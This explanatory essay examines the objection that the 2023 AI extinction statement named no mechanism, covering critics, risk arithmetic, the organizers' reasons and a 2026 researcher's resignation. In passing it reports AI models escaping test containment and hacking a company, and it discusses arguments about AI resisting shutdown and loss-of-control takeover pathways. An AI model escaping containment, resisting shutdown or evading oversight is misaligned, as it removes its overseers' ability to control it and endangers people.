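# The objection that the 2023 AI extinction statement named no mechanism

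## What did the 2023 statement say, and what did it leave out?

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI) that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Several hundred AI researchers, company executives and public figures signed it. The full text reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Newspapers and broadcasters in many countries reported it, and critics soon objected that the signers had warned that AI might kill everyone without explaining how.

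### The preamble and the signers

The sentence appears on the Center for AI Safety's web page *Statement on AI Risk*, below a four-sentence preamble. CAIS wrote there that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI", but that people could still find it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. The organizers wanted to remove that difficulty and to create common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. A researcher who had worried in private would learn that colleagues worried too, and that they now knew this about one another. The preamble does not contain the word "extinction". Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, copied the page to an Australian mailing list the day after publication with the same preamble, so CAIS did not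 add it later to answer critics.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers on the first day. The list began with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The heads of three leading AI companies came next: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. Signers from outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and the singer Grimes. A week later the Center for AI Safety said in its newsletter that the signers came from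 more than two dozen countries. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers verified each signature by email or personal contact.

The names on the statement are real, but its wording did not require a constitutional lawyer, a pop singer and a neural-network researcher to have the same danger in mind, and they may not have.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" a disaster usually means making it less likely or less severe. Extinction has no milder version, so here the word can only mean making it less likely. The statement doesn't say how to do that. One signer may want more safety research, another a licence for every large model, and a third a halt to development. Altman had criticized the longer open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, but could still sign this one. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter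 on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail was a large part of the statement's appeal to company leaders, because it didn't limit what they could do later.

"The risk of extinction" is ambiguous because people use "risk" in several ways. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the statement, later distinguished four uses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024): an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Only the last two fit naturally after "mitigating", and they can lead to different judgments. An imaginary signer might put the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten thousand. Many people would dismiss that probability by itself, but multiplied by eight billion lives it gives an expected loss of 800,000 deaths, which few governments would ignore. A person can therefore sign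 while thinking extinction very unlikely, but cannot consistently hold that the chance is zero, or so close to zero that no sensible ranking of the world's problems would include it.

The statement refers to extinction "from AI" without specifying what kind of AI, although CAIS wrote of "advanced AI" in the preamble and "advanced, future AI systems" in the press release. Signatories didn't have to believe that the chatbots of 2023 could end the human race, or specify which later system could.

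The word "from" is just as vague. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature on AI and extinction into two main pathways. In the first, people misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by using it to design a lethal pathogen. In the second, an AI system adopts goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer stop it. Unlike the first, the second usually presupposes AI at or above the human level, so someone could sign the statement while finding either pathway believable and the other absurd. Kasirzadeh has since argued for a slower pathway, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, had heard people bring up deepfakes,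 autonomous weapons, designer pathogens and algorithmic bias, and doubted that the signers agreed on which of these threatened humanity's existence.

Signers agreed that reducing the risk should be "a global priority", which means that it deserves attention and resources ahead of at least some other problems. The phrase allows for many other priorities, and the statement sets no budget. "Global" could mean that every government should act, or only that everyone has a stake in the outcome.

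The word "alongside" could mean only that AI belongs on the same list of risks as pandemics and nuclear war, or, more strongly, that it ranks equally with them. Roose took the stronger reading and wrote "on a par with", as did the writer of the press release's headline. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, called for the "same level of effort" that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The signers agreed to much less than that, since the statement's wording requires only the weaker reading.

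The phrase "such as" presents pandemics and nuclear war as examples rather than a complete list, so McKibben could sign without ranking climate change below AI. The word "other" does commit signers to the view that extinction from AI is one of the "societal-scale risks", however broad that class may be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a vast effort to prevent it, wrote that the statement sounds true both to someone who shares his view and to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* quotes his message.

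### A recommendation that takes the risk for granted

The 22-word statement recommends that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority. It presupposes that this risk exists but does not assert it. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking what it still implies. Someone who replies that mitigating this risk should *not* be a global priority still sounds as if they accept that the risk exists. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary therefore has to reject the framing altogether. Readers easily turned the presupposition into a claim. The heading on Loosley's post, for example, puts "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk" in quotation marks, although the statement does not contain those words.

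The 2023 statement presupposed that AI could cause human extinction. A call to prevent nuclear war can reasonably presuppose that nuclear war could happen, and nobody expects it to explain what a warhead does. But in 2023, people disagreed about whether AI could cause extinction.

The sentence omits a mechanism (the chain of steps from AI to the deaths), a probability, a time frame, a definition of AI, evidence, a remedy and a responsible party. An invented version that supplied all seven might read, "Because current models already help novices with dangerous biology, there is at least a one-in-fifty chance that by 2050 AI systems able to run a laboratory unaided will help someone release pathogens that kill every human being, and the governments of countries with large data centers should license such systems." This version is clumsy and may well be false, but unlike the real sentence, it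 makes specific claims that specialists could dispute. A biologist could challenge the claim about pathogens, a forecaster the one-in-fifty estimate, and a lawyer the licensing proposal.

Deutsche Welle's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of publication that the statement did not say what the risks were, how severe the signers judged them to be, how to reduce them or who should do so. The complaint about severity is only partly fair, because extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, but the signers did not say how likely they thought it was. The article also mentioned that shortly before releasing the statement, CAIS had published a discussion of Bengio's ideas on how AI might come to threaten humanity, so the organizers had addressed mechanisms elsewhere.

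### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Much of the later argument depends on how bad an outcome the signers had named. People often use "global catastrophe", "existential catastrophe" and "extinction" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus that kills 99 percent of the eight billion people alive, leaving eighty million. If they and their descendants rebuild, the event was a global catastrophe, because it harmed people on a vast scale but left survivors who could recover. If the survivors live on but can never rebuild, or if a small group seizes power in the chaos and its successors hold it forever, the event was an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost most of its prospects. It was extinction only if the eighty million die as well.

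The distinction between the first outcome and the second goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Bostrom excluded a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, which he called extremely horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, a permanent Reich would meet the definition even with billions of people still alive.

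Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that even a disaster that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive. Because people are scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, an argument that AI could wreck the world's institutions needs a further mechanism to explain how the survivors would die. In the virus example, that means explaining the deaths of the last one percent. CAIS chose the word "extinction", which needs this explanation most.

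Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the debate using "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they were synonyms, and propose reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. The United States Code, as published on GovInfo, has the same narrow definition and defines global catastrophic risk separately. The organizers used the term more broadly in their LessWrong post, where they presented a sentence about extinction as a means of bringing "AI x-risk" (short for existential risk) into public discussion. A signer who feared a permanent dictatorship more than human extinction could easily have read the sentence in that wider sense, although its wording does not cover dictatorship.

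Even a term as narrow as "extinction" needs a date, and the statement gave none. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early. The signers surely meant early extinction. But someone who expects it within ten years and someone who thinks it might happen in three hundred could both sign, even though they would want very different things from a government this year.

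Critics made four objections. One is that a warning of extinction must explain how extinction could happen, and the signers did not. Another is that nobody can test the statement, because it contains no number and nothing that an observation could contradict. Some critics object to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, because those dangers have known causes and a record of real deaths or real weapons, and the comparison may make AI seem more serious than anyone has shown it to be. The last objection is that if people who disagree about what the danger is, how large it is and what to do about it can all sign the same sentence, they agree on little.

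## Why did critics say a warning of extinction must explain how it would happen?

The day after the 2023 statement appeared, Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, published *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He asked the signers to explain their warning, which he said had alarmed people about human extinction without describing any way it could happen. He had met many of the signers, thought they were solid scientists who meant well, and was ready to work on reducing the risk himself.

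### Cristianini's argument

Cristianini wrote that extinction is "a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations". Most warnings about AI don't meet that standard, because they explain how it could cause other harms. Machine-written propaganda might wreck an election, and automation might put millions of people out of work, but humanity would survive both.

He then looked for a scenario in what the signers and others had already said. In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Cristianini found no specific pathway to extinction in that or the surrounding questions. The institute did not describe how replacement, which does sound a lot like extinction, would happen. On its website CAIS listed eight kinds of risk, and he could see how only one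 of them, the use of AI to make weapons, might end the species. Even then, CAIS seemed to him mainly worried about chemical weapons, which are already illegal. Two weeks before the statement came out, senators had twice asked Sam Altman for his worst-case scenario. Altman finally answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", which could also describe harm far short of extinction.

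Cristianini concluded that people who claim there is a route to extinction have to spell it out. Until they do, he thought, the public has "a generic sense of alarm" and can do nothing about it.

His demand for specificity is reasonable because "extinction" has a narrow meaning. His remark about the ban is weaker, since Syria joined the treaty against chemical weapons in 2013 and international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin in 2017. He could have argued instead that a gas attack kills people in one place, not everyone on Earth.

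He also went too far in suggesting that people can do nothing without a pathway. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime, decades before anyone identified the germs responsible for childbed fever. The share of the clinic's mothers who died fell from about 18 percent in April to about 2 percent in June. But Semmelweis could compare deaths before and after the change, and nobody can do that for extinction. The March letter asked for a six-month pause, but without some idea of what the pause was meant to prevent, it was hard to judge whether six months was too long, too short or irrelevant.

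### Complaints in the press

In *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*, CBS News called the statement brief and ominous and also noted that the signers had not explained how they expected AI to threaten humanity's existence. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS described some ways this could happen in an email to the broadcaster. Malicious people might use AI to design a germ deadlier than any natural one, or deliberately release an AI that tries to harm humanity. To stay competitive, people might also hand over so much of the economy to AI that nobody could switch it off.

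CAIS could describe pathways when a reporter wanted them. But Hendrycks had written about "societal-scale risks", and his examples don't go as far as extinction. A germ can be deadlier than any natural one and still leave most people alive, and people who can't switch off the machines that run their economy could be in trouble without dying out.

In June 2023 Cade Metz of The New York Times described the statement as the latest of several warnings that were "notably light on details", in an article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *How could AI destroy humanity?*. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, told Metz that people would delegate more and more decisions to AI, until turning it off was as impossible as shutting down the S&P 500. Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, imagined a system told to make money that stirs up a revolution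 in a country where it holds oil futures. Yoshua Bengio, who described no mechanism, said that the systems of 2023 were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that nobody could be sure about the next one to five years, and that this uncertainty was the problem.

These are quite different worries, and none of the three men described how the last people would die.

### Hard to assess, hard to act on, or false?

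Critics who asked for a mechanism often made three claims at once: that nobody can assess the warning, that nobody can act on it, and that it is probably false. Any of these can be true without the others.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used the formula R = H × E × V to explain the trouble with assessing the risk. R is the risk, H is the probability of the hazard, E is the exposure, meaning the value of whatever stands in harm's way, and V is its vulnerability, the share of that value the hazard would destroy. If a river has a 1 percent chance each year of flooding a village whose houses are worth $200 million, and a flood would destroy 30 percent of their value, the risk is 0.01 × $200 million × 0.3, or $600,000 a year. An engineer who disagrees can dispute any of the three figures. In the case of extinction from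 AI, the exposure is everyone, but the hazard is just "AI". Benthall objected that this word is far too imprecise for the formula, which needs a hazard specific enough to be given a probability.

People may know how to respond to a warning even if they can't assess it. If an anonymous caller reports a bomb in a station, the police clear the station even though they can't check the claim in time. Conversely, if astronomers calculated that a nearby star was about to sterilize the Earth, their colleagues could check every figure and still have no remedy to offer.

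Neither defect makes a warning false. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, did more or less call it false when he told Metz that "hypothetical" was too polite a word for talk of existential risk. The computer scientist Andrew Ng was more puzzled than dismissive, to judge by the title of his newsletter that month, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*

Critics cannot easily claim both that nobody can assess the warning and that it is probably false, because calling it probably false is an assessment. Cristianini avoided this problem because he never wrote that the signers were wrong. To make both claims, a critic needs a default rule that treats extinction as very unlikely until someone shows otherwise.

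### The burden of proof

There is a good case for requiring a warning of extinction to explain how it would happen. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and governments could not investigate every prediction and still do their other work.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that even well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked a basic principle of safety: the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For example, an official who ignores any danger with an expected toll below 80 deaths would ignore a ferry accident that would kill 800 people if its probability were below one in ten. The same official could ignore extinction, with eight billion deaths, only if its probability were below one in a hundred million. By this arithmetic, a critic can dismiss the warning only if they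 think extinction is almost impossible, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident without a mechanism to examine.

Anyone can meet such a low standard by making up a bad enough outcome. If a stranger announces that whistling on Tuesdays will end the world, the claim does not justify a public inquiry, even though nobody has shown that the chance is below one in a hundred million. A believable mechanism is usually what separates a serious warning from an invented one.

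A mechanism also gives doubters something to refute. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Sun or the other planets. They could give that answer because people had said how the collider might destroy the Earth. The 2023 statement warned of "the risk of extinction from AI" without saying how it would happen, so nobody could refute it in the same way.

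It is probably fairest to split the burden of proof. People who want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority should give some reason to think the chance isn't negligible, but they don't need to prove it or list every step. Once they have given a decent reason, critics who still want to do nothing have to argue that the chance is tiny.

### Foreseeing defeat without knowing the moves

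People who fear advanced AI reply that one can sometimes foresee an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. In TIME in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. The child can't name the moves that will beat her, since she would have to be about as good as the program to do that, but she can still be sure that she will lose.

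Chess players can use Elo ratings to predict results without predicting moves. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A beginner rated 800 can therefore expect about one point in 100,000 games against a champion rated 2,800. But this prediction rests on a great deal of evidence, because ratings come from the results of many earlier games, and nobody has a record of earlier games between humanity and a superhuman AI.

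The chess analogy applies only if AI will have aims opposed to ours and be decisively stronger than we are. Many critics deny at least one of these conditions.

A chess champion wants to win because that is the aim of the game, but Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019) argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people are wrong to expect intelligent machines to want to defeat humans. Humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social primates, and engineers need not build that drive into a machine. The usual reply is that a machine could resist people without hating anyone or wanting power for its own sake. Almost any goal would give it a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

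Events in 2026 give that reply some support. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of the infrastructure meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as TIME recounted in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The models acted against their makers' wishes without any general hostility to people, but acting this way falls far short of having a settled aim that conflicts with human survival.

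As for decisive strength, humanity and AI don't start with equal pieces as chess players do, because people own the power stations, the armies and the chip factories. A world champion with only a king left can't win, however brilliant the play, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also doubted that the gap in skill would be as large as it is in chess. They thought AI could far surpass people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, and that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in forecasting and persuasion.

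Mathematics has since proved to be one of the tasks where AI can advance quickly. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. But mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules and doesn't require control of physical infrastructure such as power stations. Aguirre's scenario matters here because in it people give up control themselves, one convenient decision at a time.

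If both conditions hold, the chess analogy implies that humanity would be defeated. But chess has only one kind of defeat, whereas an AI that had beaten humanity might rule people, ignore them or kill them. The analogy therefore supports a warning about loss of control better than one about extinction. An argument for extinction also needs a reason why people would die, for instance that the AI would use up something they need to live.

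### Why one detailed scenario can mislead

CAIS could have met Cristianini's demand by adding a scenario to the sentence, but adding details to a story tends to make it more convincing without making it more probable. Each detail lowers the story's probability or at best leaves it unchanged, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)).

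The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that an event can seem more likely when people are given a reason for it. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters thus rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although the combination cannot happen without the suspension. The invasion gave them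 a reason to expect the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

The same thing can happen with extinction. Imagine a scenario in which terrorists use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, and give each step an invented probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Invented probability | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to design such a virus | 50% | 50% |
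| A group decides to use it and makes the virus | 20% | 10% |
| Health authorities fail to contain the outbreak | 30% | 3% |
| The virus kills every last person | 2% | 0.06% |

A good novelist could make this story seem to have a one-in-ten chance of happening, when by these figures the chance is six in ten thousand. A reader who trusts the story too much may spend the whole budget on vaccines.

Now suppose that there are 20 independent routes to extinction from AI, each with the same 0.06 percent chance. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9994^20, or about 1.2 percent. If a biologist proves that the virus story is impossible, the total falls only to about 1.1 percent. But anyone who had heard only the virus story may well conclude that the danger is gone, which would be a reason for CAIS not to name just one route.

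Breaking an outcome into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove the estimate wrong. But multiplying even chances ignores the fact that a candidate who survives the first few stages has usually shown a strength that makes the later ones easier.

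The signers still need to give some details. The 20 routes in the example are invented, and someone who claims that many routes exist has to make at least a few of them believable. The routes may also share a weak point, since each has to kill even the people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations. If a critic showed that nothing could kill all of those people, the 1.2 percent would fall to zero. Cristianini's demand for an explanation is therefore more reasonable for the steps that all routes share than for the details of any particular route.

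### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The same dispute resumed in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. The first, which said the two companies were "gambling with our lives", had 169 million views five days later, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In another post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He came closest to describing a mechanism when he predicted superhuman AI able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources" (Fortune, 2026), but he didn't explain how hacking and power would lead to human extinction.

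Two days after the resignation, Emily Forlini (2026) called the post vague in her Fortune column, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, and complained that it offered no proof and no examples that the public or regulators could act on. Like Cristianini, she wanted to know what people were supposed to do, but she did not ask, as he did, how AI would kill everyone. She wanted evidence about the companies, such as emails, screenshots, a dangerous project that someone could shut down, or leaders who had ignored a warning. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who observed that Coxon had revealed nothing secret about either company.

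Coxon hardly disagreed on that last point. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would cut corners later under pressure. At least in Anthropic's case, he apparently didn't have the evidence Forlini was asking for.

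Coxon's central claim, however, was about what AI researchers believe, which other people could check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as paddo notes. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about humanity vanishing by 2030, but even he thought Coxon was in a position to report what people at the two companies think. The replies show that some of the people building AI are afraid, but not whether they are right, and paddo calls Hubinger's figure a belief and not a measurement.

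Forlini was somewhat unfair about remedies. She wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation. He did not draft any, but in a post that NDTV quoted, he raised the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also told TIME that he wanted the leading companies to at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI to build still more powerful AI. Forlini could reasonably have asked who would enforce either measure.

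He also supplied part of a mechanism when an interviewer gave him time to explain. On CNN he said that current models were not clever enough to outsmart people to the point of extinction, but that within a year or two AI might be improving itself without human help. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, he described AI agents that break into critical infrastructure and produce biological weapons on a mass scale. Specialists can argue about each of these steps, but the account doesn't explain why the agents would do this or how the weapons would reach everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after he resigned, added a little more detail. It described misuse and loss of control as the two broad paths, and warned that there is no scientific way to work out the odds.

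Lorenz had also called Coxon's posts "doomer posting". Coxon told TIME that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", because anyone could look up what the companies' own chief executives had said in public. TIME then cited the 2023 statement, which Altman and Dario Amodei had signed. Although the statement had offered no evidence of its own, it was fair evidence that Coxon's fears were not eccentric, which was the point in dispute with Lorenz. But it didn't explain how extinction would happen. Coxon said he hoped to work next on something closer to such an explanation, in the manner of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He wanted to show people "what the world will look like", but did not yet know what form the work would take.

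## Why did the organizers keep it to one sentence?

The organizers left the details out on purpose. On the day of publication, Dan Hendrycks explained to several reporters why the 2023 statement was so short. His reasons were mostly about getting hundreds of people to sign the same text and had little to do with how AI might kill people.

### One text for people who disagree

Hendrycks told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that the sentence had to suit a broad coalition of scientists, who might not agree on which risks were most likely or which remedies were best. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". He also told Meyer that "people might object to small details".

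Adding details to a statement can quickly reduce the number of people willing to sign it. Suppose a draft contains 30 proposals and each potential signer has a 95 percent chance of accepting any one of them. If those chances are independent, only about 21 percent of people (0.95^30) will accept the whole draft. The real loss would be smaller, since people who like one proposal for regulating AI tend to like others. But a single unwelcome proposal can still keep people from signing. The March 2023 letter's call for a pause attracted more than 1,000 signers, but few from the leading AI companies.

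Hendrycks's argument is a better reason for leaving out remedies than for leaving out pathways. Signatories to a list of thirty proposals would have had to agree with all of them, but CAIS could have presented the pathways as alternatives. For example, it might have written that AI could cause human extinction "because people use it to build weapons or because they lose control of it". Someone who believed only the weapons scenario could have signed that. CAIS would still have lost people who feared some other route, and people who didn't want their names next to a scenario that they or their colleagues found silly.

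There may have been many in that last group. David Krueger, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had helped push for the statement. He told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly. He said the most controversial idea had historically been that AI systems could get out of control and cause extinction. If the statement had mentioned loss of control, cautious scientists who signed it would have been endorsing the idea most likely to embarrass them.

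Hendrycks also compared the signers to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. The comparison doesn't support keeping the statement short. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which explained that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. It described a boat carrying such a bomb into a port and recommended steps the government could take. But Szilard needed only one famous signature, so he didn't have to find wording that hundreds of people could accept.

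### Why scientists had kept quiet

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He told Roose that even people in the AI community wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

Krueger said that colleagues used to mock him for worrying about extinction. Scientists also hesitated to speak because they didn't want to imply that AI was conscious or "doing something magic", although he thought an AI system could be dangerous without being self-aware or setting its own goals. He later told the Canadian parliament that he had initiated the 2023 statement, that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers had feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He had been talking about the danger for more than a decade, so he wasn't a neutral witness to how others treated it. Geoffrey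 Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely, which partly fits Krueger's account, but an employer's interests can silence people even without a taboo.

If Krueger was right about the taboo, it explains why CAIS wanted to create common knowledge. Suppose a hundred researchers all privately worry about extinction. Each would speak up if at least 20 colleagues were ready to, but each guesses that only five share the worry. They all keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess.

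Now suppose each of them receives a private letter revealing that all hundred are worried. They may still keep quiet, because nobody knows that the others got the letter too, so each expects the others to keep hiding their worry. A public list of 30 names solves this problem, because everyone can see the names and knows that everyone else can too. The other 70 now know that they wouldn't be alone in speaking up.

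Someone still had to sign first, and CAIS made that easier by collecting names before it published any. According to Roose, the organizers initially showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees signed. CAIS also verified the signatures, which helped reassure people afraid of signing alone that the other names were real. The March letter had briefly carried the names of people who had never signed it.

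None of this requires the signers to agree on a mechanism. The researchers in the example need to know how many colleagues take extinction seriously, so a colleague who fears engineered viruses counts as much as one who fears runaway machines. But they do need the word "extinction", because a milder warning about "serious risks" would not have helped them if people were afraid to say that word.

But the list showed only that its signers had endorsed the sentence. Connor Leahy of Conjecture went further in ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying it was "common knowledge" and "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real", and that the people working on the technology took them seriously. The names supported his last remark, but they could not establish that the danger itself was commonly accepted. Yann LeCun, for one, did not accept it.

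### What company heads had to gain

Meyer, less generously, suspected that the missing detail appealed to company heads. He added that the sentence made their technology sound powerful, which suits a company that sells it. Sam Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly contained more nuance, but that it dropped the call for a pause.

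Hendrycks's account and Meyer's both predict that company heads would sign the sentence and refuse the longer letter. Hendrycks's explanation is that the sentence was short so that people who disagreed could all sign it, while Meyer's is that the company heads wanted credit for concern without committing to anything. Meyer's account doesn't explain why academics or Bill McKibben signed, since they had no AI products to promote. It also has to allow for Altman's other public statements that month, in which he backed government licences for the makers of the largest models and an international agency to oversee AI. Licensing is a definite proposal, though it may well suit a company that can afford the lawyers. The brevity probably attracted different people for different reasons.

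A longer text would also have had to deal with views that Krueger expressed in his testimony to the Canadian parliament. He said that developers can instil goals in AI systems only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to divert resources that people need to survive. That is at least the outline of a mechanism. He also suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, a proposal that the head of an AI company would probably not have signed.

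Insiders later signed a more definite statement. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Their request doesn't oblige any company to slow down, however.

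### The response in London and Washington

Politicians noticed the sentence quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said within days that people would be concerned by reports likening AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and that his government was looking at it very carefully. When reporters asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about the statement, she gave an answer that would have suited almost any warning about AI. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to be reduced before anyone could seize its opportunities.

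Sunak made more use of the sentence that autumn. In a speech on 26 October 2023 he quoted all of it, after describing how AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and how humanity might lose control of a superintelligent system. He then told his listeners they didn't need to lose sleep over the risk yet. The following week he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration containing the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

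President Biden issued an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, and the dangers it listed included models that help people make biological weapons and models that evade human control by deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the sentence caused. Britain had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already met Biden in May. Sunak's speech is the best evidence that such a short sentence is useful to a politician, since he could hardly have read out a list of 30 interventions. But officials needed descriptions of particular dangers to write rules, and they had to look elsewhere for those.

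### What the public made of it

On 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, showed the sentence to American adults in an online poll. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, its follow-up report, put agreement at 59 percent and disagreement at 26 percent. Most people, then, didn't need a mechanism to agree. But the poll came after several days of publicity and had no comparison group of people who had missed it, so it can't show that the statement changed anyone's mind. Respondents could also agree that something should be a global priority without having to do or give up anything.

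Of the respondents who disagreed, 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some accepted that it might pose other risks. Many thought AI was not a threat yet, often adding that other dangers were more imminent. Another 8.8 percent said AI would remain under human control, and 5 percent said it couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. The statement didn't mention sentience, so this last group had imagined a mechanism for themselves and then rejected it. That mechanism resembled the one Krueger said scientists were afraid of being associated with. A line of explanation might have helped here.

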